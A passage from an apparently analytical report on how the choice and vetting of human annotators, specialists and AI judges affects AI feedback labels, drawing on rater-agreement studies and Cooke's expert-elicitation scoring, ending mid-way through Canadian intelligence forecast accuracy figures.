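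OpenAI ran a similar check for InstructGPT in 2022 and found a much smaller effect. It split its labellers into five groups, trained reward models on the choices of four groups and tested them on the fifth. The reward models correctly predicted 69.6% of the held-out group's choices, compared with 72.4% of the choices of labellers they were trained on. OpenAI also hired contractors who supplied no training data, and they preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 about as often as the training labellers did.

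The difference probably arises mainly from what the annotators contributed. Annotators who write questions choose the topic, wording and wrong answers, all of which a model can pick up on, while those who compare two outputs only choose between texts that a model produced. People who compare a good answer with a poor one will also often make the same choice.

The milder result also offers limited reassurance, because OpenAI found its held-out contractors through the same vendors as the others. The test could therefore detect the quirks of particular labellers, but not a preference shared by the whole workforce, such as one for long, confident answers.

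Restricted pools both judge existing data and write new examples. Enabled Intelligence's annotators mostly judge photographs taken by others. Staff of the National Nuclear Security Administration also wrote the example prompts used to test Anthropic's classifier. If a handful of physicists wrote those prompts, the test may measure how well the classifier handles questions phrased as a physicist would phrase them, and a teenager or a foreign engineer might put the same question differently. Prompts sent by Anthropic's own testers were a small check on this.

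### Screening out inconsistent annotators

Developers also change a pool when they remove people from it, even if they only mean to improve quality. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examined ratings from *PluriHarms* (2026), in which about 100 Americans scored prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. Many annotators were inconsistent. The median annotator's scores for two very similar prompts differed by at least 15 points more than a third of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to the same request in different words.

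The less consistent half of the annotators also rated prompts as less harmful, by 13 points on average, so removing them makes the dataset stricter overall. According to the paper, removing them changed the majority label between harmful and harmless for 18.6% of prompts.

The 18.6% figure may be too high. In the detailed analysis, Ghafouri and colleagues simulated panels of five annotators. The majority label changed for 17 prompts when they drew panels only from the more consistent half of annotators, and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. Together, these counts would be 18.6% of about 150 prompts. If the figure comes from adding them, removing the less consistent annotators changed the label for about 11% of prompts, which is still a large effect for what looks like routine quality control.

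The method for identifying inconsistent raters has a further problem. It compared how much each person's ratings varied among prompts on the same theme with how much they varied across random selections of prompts. By this measure, someone who gives every nuclear prompt a score of 90 looks perfectly consistent, while someone who gives 5 to a question about reactor cooling and 100 to a question about weapon design looks erratic. The nuclear experts had to distinguish between such questions, so this kind of screening could remove the people with the most relevant knowledge.

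Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether screening produces a better reward model. They found that demographics, politics and psychological traits predicted almost none of the raters' inconsistency, so there is little reason to expect a background investigation to select more consistent raters.

By contrast, OpenAI found in its InstructGPT work that held-out contractors who had not taken the screening test had preferences similar to those of the training labellers, who had passed it. Screening may matter little when one answer is clearly better, as was often the case in the InstructGPT comparisons, and much more for prompts near the line between harmful and harmless.

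A project can also design its entry test to screen out less disagreement. Goyal and colleagues required applicants to get 75% of their screening questions right, but left out ambiguous examples about African Americans and LGBTQ people so that the test would not favour one side of the disagreement they wanted to study. OpenAI's screening for InstructGPT did nearly the opposite by favouring labellers who agreed with its researchers, which made it a poor way to find out where the researchers were wrong.

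### From crowdworkers to cleared annotators

The experiment by Ali and colleagues is most relevant to restricted labelling pools as a demonstration that changing the annotators can change a language model's behaviour, even when the method and the amount of data stay the same. The differences between groups don't have to be large or uniform to have this effect. Agreement on toxicity within each group was only 0.33 to 0.44, and the models still differed.

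The size of the effect carries over much less well, because all these researchers chose material likely to divide people. Agis Lerner and colleagues picked the 1,500 most disputed pairs from a larger set, and Pei and Jurgens favoured comments of middling offensiveness. The gaps would probably be smaller on a random sample of comments, and smaller still for clear photographs of aircraft. The measured gaps are more relevant to a cleared annotator deciding whether an angry message is a threat, or which of two pieces of policy advice is better.

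The annotators' working conditions differ too. Ali and colleagues' participants read short definitions, rated five answers and typically finished in about ten minutes. Cleared annotators may take a course, work full time to the same guidelines and have a supervisor who corrects them. This should raise their agreement with each other and leave less room for personal background. It could also give them shared habits that comparing men with women, or Democrats with Republicans, would not reveal. The gap between cleared and uncleared annotators could therefore be larger or smaller than the 3 to 5 points found between demographic groups.

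These studies also did not select people for knowledge, but Goyal and colleagues describe two earlier studies that come closer. Waseem found that amateurs were more likely than feminist and antiracist activists to mislabel tweets as racist or sexist, so the activists' knowledge seems to have helped. Davidson and colleagues tested a classifier trained on experts' labels and found that it flagged tweets in language associated with Black Americans as sexist at nearly twice the rate of tweets in language associated with white Americans.

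## How far vetted specialists agree when they rate AI answers

Licensed specialists can disagree badly about the same AI answers, although developers often treat their ratings as correct because they know the subject. A model trained on a restricted pool's ratings may therefore learn the habits of the particular specialists the developer happened to hire. This differs from the risk with crowdworkers, who may misjudge a chatbot's medical advice because they know little medicine.

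### Three psychiatrists and three standards

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot answers to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis, addiction and ADHD. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes together discussing the scales and practising on other examples. Each then independently rated every answer from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on eight factors, such as empathy and severity of potential harm.

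The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the answers themselves:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\text{variance between answers}}{\text{variance between answers} + \text{variance between raters} + \text{remaining variance}}$$

The agreement measure is 1 if the raters always agree on each answer's score. It falls if one rater is stricter than another, or if they differ about which answers are better. Across the eight factors it ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and by a common rule of thumb, anything below 0.40 is poor. On the worst factor, about 9% of the variation in scores came from differences between the answers.

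These figures may make the psychiatrists look further apart than they were. Most of the answers were fairly safe, with the three raters' average scores for severity of harm at 3.9, 4.3 and 4.7. When answers are nearly equal in quality, the correlation is close to zero even if raters never differ by more than a point. A set with more dangerous answers might well have produced a higher correlation.

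Specialists disagreed more about answers on suicidal thoughts and self-harm than about answers on most other topics. Their ratings differed from the panel's average by 0.60 points for suicidal thoughts and 0.57 for self-harm, compared with 0.46 for ADHD. The gap between suicidal thoughts and ADHD is statistically significant but only about a seventh of a point, and specialists disagreed as much about hallucinations as about suicidal thoughts.

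Agreement was lowest on boundaries and ethical disclaimers, or how clearly a chatbot explains its limits and recommends professional help. One psychiatrist, Rater C, gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers (92%), while Rater A's scores ranged over 3, 4 and 5. When A gave a 4, C gave a 2 in 96% of cases. That is only slightly above C's overall rate, so C was applying a standard that almost no answer met, rather than marking down the answers that A liked. C's scores therefore contain little information about which answers were better.

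In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists described three outlooks. Rater A put safety first and generally passed an answer that avoided harm, even if it offered little therapeutic help. Rater B cared most about whether the person would seek help, so a safe but cold answer could fail. Rater C emphasised culture and circumstances. Because a chatbot cannot determine who is reading or what help they can get, C wanted it to state explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional. For A, it was enough that the chatbot suggested professional help and didn't claim to offer therapy.

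The ratings fit these outlooks less neatly than the paper suggests. On both harm factors, a 5 means no harm, and C gave the highest scores of the three raters. C therefore rated the answers as the least harmful, unless C reversed the scale, but the paper takes these scores to mean that C found them the most harmful. Each outlook also belongs to only one person, who explained the ratings after giving them. Nobody rated an answer twice, so some of the disagreement could be ordinary inconsistency.

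### What a larger panel could settle

Jafari and colleagues argue that neither averaging nor a larger pool can resolve this disagreement. That is partly right. If a single rater's reliability is $r$, the reliability of the average of $k$ similar raters is

$$R_k = \frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

For boundaries, $r$ is 0.087. The average of three psychiatrists' ratings has a reliability of 0.22, but the average of thirty would reach 0.74, which is good by the same rule of thumb. A second group of thirty would give similar average scores.

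This assumes that other psychiatrists vary about as much as these three, but a sample of three is too small to establish that. C's standard for disclaimers may be rare, or half the profession may hold it. A larger panel could show how common each outlook is, and its average would settle at a level that depended on that mix.

With three raters, the average depends heavily on who they are. The table uses each psychiatrist's mean score to show how the average would change if someone who scores like A replaced C, or someone who scores like C replaced A.

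| Factor | A | B | C | Panel average | Second A replaces C | Second C replaces A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 | 3.16 | 3.73 | 2.60 |
| Empathy and validation | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 | 3.59 | 4.01 | 3.18 |
| Active listening | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 | 3.73 | 3.87 | 3.60 |
| Severity of harm (5 = no harm) | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 | 4.33 | 4.19 | 4.47 |

If a developer required an average of at least 3 for boundaries, the same chatbot answers would pass with the original panel but fail if a second C replaced one of the raters. The replacement would matter less for a reward model trained on comparisons, because uniform strictness barely affects them.

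More raters would not show which standard is right. Part of that question is for the rubric's designers to decide. The rubric required a "clear role statement" for a score of 4 and described a 2 as having no disclaimer and overstepping into diagnosis or treatment. An answer that recommends a doctor, gives no diagnosis and contains no statement that it comes from an AI fits neither description. If the designers set a rule for scoring such answers, psychiatrists extending the designers' judgment, in Coyne's sense, could apply it whether or not they agreed with it. Whether reminders that an answer comes from an AI help people in distress is a factual question, which has to be answered by studying what users do next.

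### Narrow questions and shared training

Agreement among the same specialists can vary widely with the task. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested how chatbots respond to people in a suicidal or self-harm crisis. Each conversation has its own checklist, with items such as whether the reply gives a suitable crisis line. Three licensed clinicians made 2,908 yes-or-no judgments on these items, and their chance-corrected agreement was 0.64. When the same clinicians rated whether individual chatbot messages were safe and fit to send, their agreement was only 0.03 to 0.05, so the researchers discarded those ratings.

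The drop may be partly a statistical artefact. The clinicians gave the same verdict on whether replies avoided moralising 86% of the time, but their agreement after correcting for chance was only 0.21. About 90% of replies passed, so raters who passed 90% of replies at random would usually agree too. The same could have happened with the safety ratings if the clinicians considered nearly every message safe.

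Agreement also varied within the checklist, with 0.77 on whether a reply pointed to the right resources and 0.33 on whether it recognised the user's distress. The instructions did not say whether a reply had to name the distress or could show recognition by acting on it, much as the psychiatrists' rubric did not say how to treat implicit disclaimers. Rein and colleagues attribute the low agreement to this ambiguity, having ruled out that the distress was too subtle or the criteria too vague. They have not yet tested this explanation by giving clinicians clearer instructions.

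With training and a detailed rubric, clinicians can agree well even about suicide. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations, with three clinicians rating each one. They trained together first and received feedback after every 30 conversations. Their agreement was 0.77, whereas the psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues scored 0.15 on a version of the same statistic. *VERA-MH* (2026), which describes the test the clinicians were checking, credits narrower questions and a flow structure with helping to raise agreement. The conversations also ranged from good practice to serious danger, which makes agreement easier.

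All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, and Bentley and colleagues warn that the company's culture and risk rules may have inflated the clinicians' agreement. Their most common sharp disagreement was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", partly because a single item on the form could decide the rating.

### Physicians and OpenAI's clinicians

HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers, has a much larger panel. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote its 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts from 186 of these physicians on whether an answer met a criterion. The physicians split on 22.5% of cases. Since 77% of verdicts were "met", two people guessing at that rate would agree about 65% of the time. Almost every case had just two graders, so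 the split rate implies an agreement score, corrected for chance, of roughly 0.36.

Unlike with the psychiatrists, it mattered little which physician was grading. Differences in physicians' overall strictness explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, while differences between criteria explained 15.8% and the other 81.8% depended on the particular case. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven unusually strict or lenient physicians, the rate of disagreement fell by only 0.06 percentage points. Swapping one physician for another would barely change a model's average score, though it could change many individual labels. If these case-by-case differences are random, they should do less harm in training than a consistent bias.

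Some of the disagreement looks avoidable. Physicians split on 28% of cases in which the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, compared with about 13% of cases with medical uncertainty and about 13% of those with no uncertainty. Supplying the missing details could therefore help more than recruiting better doctors, although this factor explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Some of the rest may come from individual physicians grading inconsistently, but this can't be checked because no physician graded the same case twice.

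OpenAI has since released HealthBench Professional, which *InclusionMed* (2026) describes as 525 cases, each with criteria written by physicians. *Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* (2026) compared the benchmark's criteria with clinical guidelines. Of 985 clinical criteria, 881 had support in a guideline and 28 contradicted one. A language model did most of the checking, with an estimated error rate of up to 3%, so some of those 28 may not be real contradictions. This is mildly reassuring about the physicians' knowledge, at least on questions that guidelines cover.

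OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes work on mental health conversations with more than 170 clinicians, who wrote ideal answers, advised the company and rated model outputs. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 answers, and experts agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether an answer was desirable.

That range is hard to interpret without knowing what share of answers the experts called desirable. If it was half, the corrected agreement would be 0.42 to 0.54, but if it was 80%, it would be only 0.09 to 0.28. The clinicians also found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers from the new model than from GPT-4o. An improvement of that size can be real even if experts disagree about many individual answers, but it reflects the standards of the clinicians OpenAI chose.

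### Eleven consultants, eleven models

An experiment in intensive care shows how specialists' differences can carry over into models. In *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*, Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023) used labels from 11 consultants at a Glasgow hospital, who had each graded the same 60 patient records from A (stable) to E (severely unstable) using six measurements such as heart rate and blood pressure. The researchers trained a separate model on each consultant's labels and ran all 11 models on 2,600 records from another database.

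The models' average agreement was only 0.255, and no pair scored above 0.48. One consultant gave the middle grade, C, to 2 of the 60 patients, while another gave it to 22. On the new patients, their models assigned it 1.4% and 12.5% of the time, respectively. Both models had reproduced their own consultant's labels well, so the consultants' different habits plausibly explain why the models diverged.

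However, models trained on only sixty examples can be unstable. To measure how much of the disagreement came from the consultants, the researchers would have needed to train several models on different sets of patients labelled by the same consultant. The models in the study were also simple classifiers working with numbers, not language models.

Combining all 11 consultants' labels by majority vote did not solve the problem. The resulting model scored 0.254 on a 0-to-1 measure of accuracy, compared with 0.438 for one that used only the consultants whose labels a model could reproduce well. Sylolypavan and colleagues recommend checking how well a model can reproduce each consultant's labels before combining them. Like screening out inconsistent raters, excluding consultants on this basis could remove an expert who notices something the model cannot detect.

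### AI judges tuned to a few experts

Specialists are expensive, so developers use a small number of their ratings to choose or tune AI judges. Rein and colleagues compared 455 possible panels of three AI judges, drawn from 15 models, with their three clinicians on 75 conversations. The panel they chose then graded 53,850 replies from 25 chatbots. Its agreement with individual clinicians was 0.73, higher than the clinicians' agreement with each other (0.64).

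This does not make the panel more expert than the clinicians, because a vote among three judges has fewer random errors than one person's labels. When the researchers tested their chosen judges on conversations left out of the selection, agreement was still 0.73, but the same clinicians labelled those conversations. Testing whether the agreement holds for other annotators would require new clinicians.

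Rankings seem less sensitive than scores to the choice of judge. When Rein and colleagues regraded the replies from one run with three entirely different judges, the order of the chatbots hardly changed, but their scores fell by an average of 4.5 points out of 100. This is somewhat reassuring for developers who only want to know which of two models is better, but not for those who set a minimum score for release.

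HealthBench shows the same problem with scores. On a measure that gives equal weight to "met" and "not met" verdicts, GPT-4.1, OpenAI's original judge, scored 0.709 against physicians' labels, according to *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026). *MeditronFO* (2026) reports 0.698 for another judge, Gemma-4-31B, and 0.672 for physicians compared with each other. The two judges match physicians about equally well, yet Gemma scored one OpenAI model 6.9 points higher than GPT-4.1 did on the full test and 6.4 points lower on a subset whose criteria several physicians had agreed on. Some of the gap may come from the model writing new answers, but similar agreement with experts doesn't make two judges interchangeable.

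AI judges can also miss the most harmful cases. In work by Bentley and colleagues, an AI judge agreed with the clinicians' majority at 0.81, and three other models did about as well. But depending on the model, the judges missed 15% to 23% of the ratings that the clinicians had put in the most harmful category. Each judge was highly consistent when it repeated the task, so running it again would mostly produce the same misses.

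### Idiosyncrasy in a restricted pool

These panels suggest that vetting alone does not make annotators agree. Cleared annotators who take the same course and work for the same contractor probably resemble the clinicians at Spring Health, and the main risk is that they all make the same mistake. Specialists an agency gathers from different laboratories to test a model may be more like the three psychiatrists. One biologist might call an answer dangerous if it describes any working method, while another might do so only if it would save a trained person time. The model's safety score would then depend on which of them rated the answers.

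An ordinary developer could hire thirty more biologists to reduce each rater's effect on the average, but an agency may not be able to if only a few dozen people have the right clearance and knowledge. One person's standard could therefore shape a model for years. The shortage also makes it tempting to send each item to a single annotator, which would leave no way to tell from the labels whether a second specialist would have disagreed.

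## Expert judgement checked against known answers

Nobody had correct answers to check the clinicians' ratings against. Risk analysts, however, have a long record of such checks from expert elicitation, a procedure in which they ask specialists to state an unknown quantity as a set of probabilities. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, trace the first attempt to standardise the procedure to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 study of reactor safety, which found big differences of opinion among the experts. Elicitation suits quantities that people could measure in principle but not in practice, such as how poisonous a new chemical is to humans.

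### From ranges to weights

In 1988 Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed a way to score experts, now known as the classical model. Each expert answers target questions, which are the ones the organisers need answered, and seed questions from the same field, whose answers the organisers already know or will soon learn. General-knowledge questions make poor seed questions, because experts do no better on them than other people, and their results don't predict how well they will do in their own field.

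For every question, the expert gives three numbers: a low value that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a best guess that it is equally likely to fall above or below, and a high value that it has a 5% chance of exceeding. The low and high values enclose a 90% range. Together the three numbers mark out four intervals, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. If $p_k$ are these expected shares and $s_k$ are the actual shares over $N$ seed questions, the mismatch is

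$$T = 2N\sum_{k=1}^{4} s_k \ln\frac{s_k}{p_k}$$

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a mismatch at least this large by chance. Organisers calculate it using a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. It runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

Take an overconfident expert whose 90% ranges catch only 4 of 10 true values, when they should catch about 9. Suppose three of the true values fall below her ranges, three fall above, and two land in each of the inner intervals. Then

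$$T = 20\left(0.6\ln\frac{0.3}{0.05} + 0.4\ln\frac{0.2}{0.45}\right) \approx 15.0$$

This gives a calibration score of about 0.0018. The chi-square distribution is only an approximation with so few questions, but a direct calculation also indicates poor calibration. If her 90% ranges were well calibrated, the chance of six or more of the ten true values falling outside them would be about 1 in 7,000. A colleague whose ranges contain nine of the ten true values, with four in one inner interval and five in the other, scores 0.68.

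Calibration alone would favour experts who give uselessly wide ranges, so the organisers also calculate an information score, which rises as an expert concentrates probability more tightly within the span of values under consideration. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores. Suppose the overconfident expert has an information score of 3 and her colleague has a score of 1, which is about as large a gap as panels usually produce. The products are 0.0054 and 0.68, so the overconfident expert gets less than 1% of the weight.

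In practice she would probably get no weight, because the organisers also exclude experts who score below a minimum for calibration. They choose the minimum that gives the weighted panel its best combined score on the seed questions, then take a weighted average of the remaining experts' probability distributions.

Colson and Cooke describe a panel of nine specialists on invasive species in the Great Lakes. Its 13 seed questions covered figures such as fish catches and spending on angling in 2006, which government reports published after the interviews. Performance weighting gave all the weight to two experts. The one who received 65% had given the least informative ranges in the panel. The expert with the most informative ranges had the worst calibration score, about two in a billion. The panel's calibration score was 0.044 with equal weights and 0.93 with performance weights.

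### How many experts pass

Most experts do badly on this test. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) reports on 49 panels run since 2006, on subjects from volcanoes to bioterrorism. Only 133 of the 516 experts scored above 0.05. Across a subset of 33 panels, about a third of the experts scored below 0.0001, but about two thirds of those panels had at least two experts who scored above 0.05. Most panels therefore include well-calibrated experts, but the organisers need the seed questions to identify them.

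Colleagues' opinions of an expert are a poor substitute for testing that expert against known answers. Colson and Cooke cite a review of six panels in which experts ranked one another. The rankings matched experience and publication records but not performance. An agency that lets its most respected annotators settle disagreements may likewise be relying on reputations that don't reflect accuracy.

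The calibration score can also be too harsh, because it treats the seed questions as independent. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, examined a panel on political violence in which eight of the 21 seed questions asked for the number of terrorist attacks in 2016, each in a different region. An unexpected worldwide surge in attacks that year could have caused an expert to miss all eight. In simulations with related questions, the usual score fell below 0.05 for up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts, instead of the intended 5%.

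Calleo estimated that the 21 questions carried about as much information as 11 independent ones, although other reasonable assumptions gave between 8 and 15. All 15 experts who answered every question had scored below 0.001. Using 11 instead of 21 raised their scores, but only one came close to 0.05, so the panel still looks poorly calibrated. Across 45 studies, which partly overlap with the 49 panels, 75% of experts scored below 0.05. If each study's questions carried only as much information as half that number of independent ones, 53% of experts would still score below 0.05.

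An agency that tests annotators on images would face the same problem, because twenty pictures of one airfield on one day may reveal little more about their skill than one picture would.

### Errors in the same direction

Known answers also let researchers measure how strongly experts' errors correlate. Kallen and Cooke (2002), in *Expert aggregation with dependence*, recorded whether each expert's best guess was above or below the true value, then correlated these results between experts. In a panel of eight experts on how radioactive material disperses, the average correlation was 0.55. All eight erred in the same direction on 10 of the 23 seed questions, while fewer than one such question would be expected if their errors were independent. Among five property specialists forecasting office rents, the average correlation was 0.32.

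Kallen and Cooke rejected independence among experts in 12 of the 26 panels they tested, and called this weaker evidence of dependence than many would have expected. But they rejected it in none of the 12 panels with 13 or fewer seed questions, and in 12 of the 14 panels with more. The short tests were probably too weak to detect shared errors, so the true share of panels with dependent experts is likely to be higher.

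Later work fits that reading. *An investigation of dependence in expert judgement studies with multiple experts* (Wilson, 2017) covered every study in Delft University of Technology's database of these panels, and found that correlations between experts were more common than correlations among one expert's answers to different questions. *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) calculated where each true value fell within each expert's probability distribution, and found an average correlation of 0.39 between experts in 40 panels. By the formula for the effective number of raters, even an enormous panel with that correlation would be worth only about 2.6 independent experts. Most of the panel did badly on some questions, and differences between questions explained 40% of the variation in where the true values fell, compared with 8% for differences between experts.

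Accounting for the correlation between experts can help, but how much depends on the method. In the studies where Wilson found correlated experts, models that accounted for the correlation produced better forecasts. Hartley and French (2021), in *Bayesian Modelling of Dependence Between Experts*, grouped similar experts into clusters and used the seed questions to correct their biases. Compared with the classical model, this gave similar best estimates and wider ranges, which were better calibrated but less informative. An earlier formula that Kallen and Cooke tried on the dispersion panel did worse than equal weights, with a calibration score of 0.0001 compared with 0.15.

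### The dispute over weighting

Supporters of the classical model claim that performance weights beat equal weights. Critics reply that the early comparisons were circular. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) sets out two objections. Cooke and his colleague Louis Goossens judged the competing methods by calibration multiplied by information, the same formula that sets the performance weights. They also used the same seed questions to set the weights and to judge the result.

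The standard remedy for the second objection is cross-validation, in which analysts set the weights on some of the seed questions and test them on the rest. With ten questions, there are 45 ways to choose eight for setting the weights and two for testing, and the analysts average the results over all of them. In Colson and Cooke's 33 panels, performance weights had the higher combined score in 31 when the analysts reused the questions, and still did in 26 under cross-validation. In the larger set of 49 panels, Cooke and colleagues found that performance weights scored higher in 42 under cross-validation. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of that would be about 1 in 5 million.

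Those wins came from narrower ranges. On the held-back questions, equal weights were slightly better calibrated, with an average calibration score of 0.54 against 0.43 for performance weights. Whether performance weights are better overall therefore depends on how much informative ranges are worth, which is set in the combined score by multiplying calibration by informativeness. This is the critics' first objection, and cross-validation doesn't resolve it.

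Cooke and colleagues also compared the methods by distance from the truth, a measure not used to set the weights. The simple average of experts' best guesses missed by 58% more than the performance-weighted forecast. Much of that gap came from averaging best guesses instead of combining full probability distributions, since the simple average also missed by 29% more than an equally weighted combination of full distributions. The two figures imply that equal weights missed by about 22% more than performance weights when both methods combined full distributions. This comparison avoids the circular formula but appears to reuse the seed questions, so neither reply addresses both objections.

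There is better evidence that experts differ in skill. Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers to each question among the members of a panel, 1,000 times per panel, to see how much the experts would differ by chance. In 20 of the 49 panels, the real experts' average calibration was higher than in 95% of the shuffled versions. Luck alone would produce two or three such panels.

Ten or twenty questions may not be enough to identify the best expert reliably. Cooke and Goossens (2008), in *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, report that a single expert received all the weight in 15 of 45 panels. The choice of expert can depend on which questions are used. In a panel of 20 experts on melting ice sheets, eight received weight on at least one subset of the seed questions, and seven of those eight went from no weight to all of it depending on which three questions the analysts held back.

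Calleo's simulations suggest a compromise, which is to weight experts by their test scores without setting a minimum score. In panels of eight simulated experts, this reduced the error on new questions by 16% to 19% compared with equal weights. Weights with the optimised minimum, which usually put nearly all the weight on one or two experts, ranged from 6% better than equal weights to 1% worse. The simulations matter because most of the other evidence comes from Cooke and his collaborators, who have a stake in the method. For a restricted pool, they are also a reason not to give one annotator control of the labels on the basis of a short test.

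Weighting helps less when the members are alike. In *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, Zheng and Zhang (2026) used a related scoring rule to weight language models answering exam questions. On the harder exam, with three strong models, weighting scored 88.0% and a majority vote scored 87.0%. With seven models of mixed quality, weighting mainly stopped the weaker models from outvoting the better ones. It scored 87.8%, compared with 84.2% for a majority vote and 88.0% for the best model alone.

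### Agreement, panel size and two measures of accuracy

Cooke's 2025 paper is the most direct test of whether agreement among experts or having more experts makes a panel more accurate. It covers 40 panels, each with at least ten experts and ten seed questions, for a total of about 10,000 forecasts with known answers.

Agreement among experts did not predict how well a panel performed. Cooke also checked whether, within each panel, experts who tended to be right or wrong on the same questions as their colleagues were better calibrated. The average correlation was close to zero (−0.08), but individual panels showed strong relationships in both directions. The experts who agreed most with the others were the best calibrated in well-calibrated panels and the worst calibrated in poorly calibrated ones. This is almost inevitable, since anyone who agrees with people who are usually wrong must usually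 be wrong too. Agreement is therefore useful only to someone who already knows whether the panel is well calibrated.

Panel size had opposite effects on two measures of accuracy: the percentage error of the panel's average best guess and the average of the experts' calibration scores. So did dependence, which here means the tendency of experts' best guesses to fall on the same side of the truth.

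| | Percentage error of the average guess | Experts' average calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Panels with more experts | Worse | Better |
| Panels with more dependence | Better | Worse |

None of these relationships was strong, and Cooke counted some results as "indicative" when chance would produce them up to a fifth of the time.

The measures give different results because wild guesses affect them differently. Suppose the true value is 10, nine experts guess 10, and a tenth guesses 10,000. The average guess is 1,009, an error of almost 10,000%. Each additional expert increases the chance of such a guess, while experts who think alike are less likely to make one. Calibration depends only on which interval the true value fell into, so an expert who is off by a factor of a thousand is penalised no more than one whose range just missed.

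Such guesses are so common in the real panels that the average error never stabilised as Cooke added more forecasts. In the 49 panels of the earlier study, the average best guess missed by 1,472 times the true value. The midpoint of the combined probability distributions missed by 3.8 times the true value with equal weights and 2.2 times with performance weights. In the example, the tenth expert supplies only a tenth of the combined probability, so that expert's guess hardly moves the midpoint.

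Cooke also compares the 1,472 with a figure of about 23,000 for the 40 panels, which were larger on average, as evidence that bigger panels do worse. That comparison is weak because, as he notes, averages of such errors are unstable. One forecast in the set was out by eight orders of magnitude, which could account for the whole difference.

The correlation between larger panels and better calibration must reflect other differences between large and small panels, such as their subjects or how the organisers ran them, because an eleventh expert cannot improve the calibration of the first ten. The arithmetic does support Cooke's (2026) recommendation, in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, that organisers should combine experts' probability distributions, not their best guesses.

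Whether adding more experts helps therefore depends on the kind of answer they give. On a ten-point danger scale, nobody can be wrong by a factor of a thousand, so averaging more raters works much as the earlier formulas predict. But if an agency asks how many weeks of work a chatbot's answer would save a bomb-maker, one extra specialist who says 5,000 could ruin the average. Using the median guess, or asking for ranges and combining them, would limit the effect of such an extreme estimate.

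### From seed questions to labels

The Delft panels were made up of established specialists, so their results are a good reason not to take a cleared or licensed annotator's confidence at face value. The panels' failure rate cannot be applied to annotators' labels, however, because someone who gives ranges that are far too narrow may still tell a bomber from a transport plane every time.

The classical model also has a version for yes-or-no questions, in which experts assign each event a probability such as 10% or 90%. An agency could ask annotators how likely each aircraft is to be real, then score them on the images where later evidence has shown the answer. The Delft panels provide no evidence on how well this would work, because their experts all gave ranges.

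The results would depend heavily on which seed images are chosen. In the earlier example, only one of the five annotators could recognise decoys. All five would score the same on images of ordinary aircraft, but including a few known decoys would reveal her skill. Whoever chooses the images must therefore already know that decoys are a problem. The annotators must also not know the answers beforehand, which is hard to ensure if many people in their office worked on the original case.

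For many sensitive labels, no such test is possible. An agency can't let someone try to build a nuclear weapon to check whether a chatbot's answer would help. It could use seed questions about the underlying physics, but a physicist who gets every figure right may still misjudge how much those figures would help a novice. For Cooke and Goossens, the key question about any seed is whether the people relying on the panel accept that doing well on it is relevant to the real task. If no seeds meet that standard, they advise organisers to drop performance weighting and pursue a more modest goal, such as surveying the range of expert opinion.

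Other labels concern what a model ought to say. When annotators apply the designers' policy, the designers can use their own rulings as seed questions, but the scores then measure how faithfully annotators follow the policy, including its mistakes. When annotators vote on what the policy should be, there is no answer to score them against, and an officer's perfect record at labelling aircraft doesn't justify giving him extra votes on whether a model should advise a governor to call in the army.

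## Intelligence analysts in experiments and forecasting records

Intelligence analysts' forecasts can serve as seed questions because they can eventually be checked against what happened. They are therefore the best public record of how accurate people with clearances are. Experiments on intelligence staff are fewer and smaller, but they can reveal biases that forecasting records would not show.

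### Fifteen Canadian analysts

Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts by 15 analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa for the Canadian government between March 2005 and December 2011. In internal versions of their reports, the analysts put a number from 0 to 10 beside each forecast. For example, they gave 1 out of 10 to the chance that either of two countries would decide to start a war within six months.

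The analysts' forecasts were on the correct side of 50% in 94% of cases. For a randomly chosen pair of events, one that happened and one that didn't, there was also a 94% chance that the analysts had given the higher probability to the one that happened. The figure was 95% for senior analysts and 91% for junior analysts.

Mandel and Barnes also calculated the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

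$$B=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i-o_i)^2$$

Here $f_i$ is the probability that the analysts gave to event $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. Their score breaks down as follows:

$$0.074 = 0.240 - 0.182 + 0.016$$

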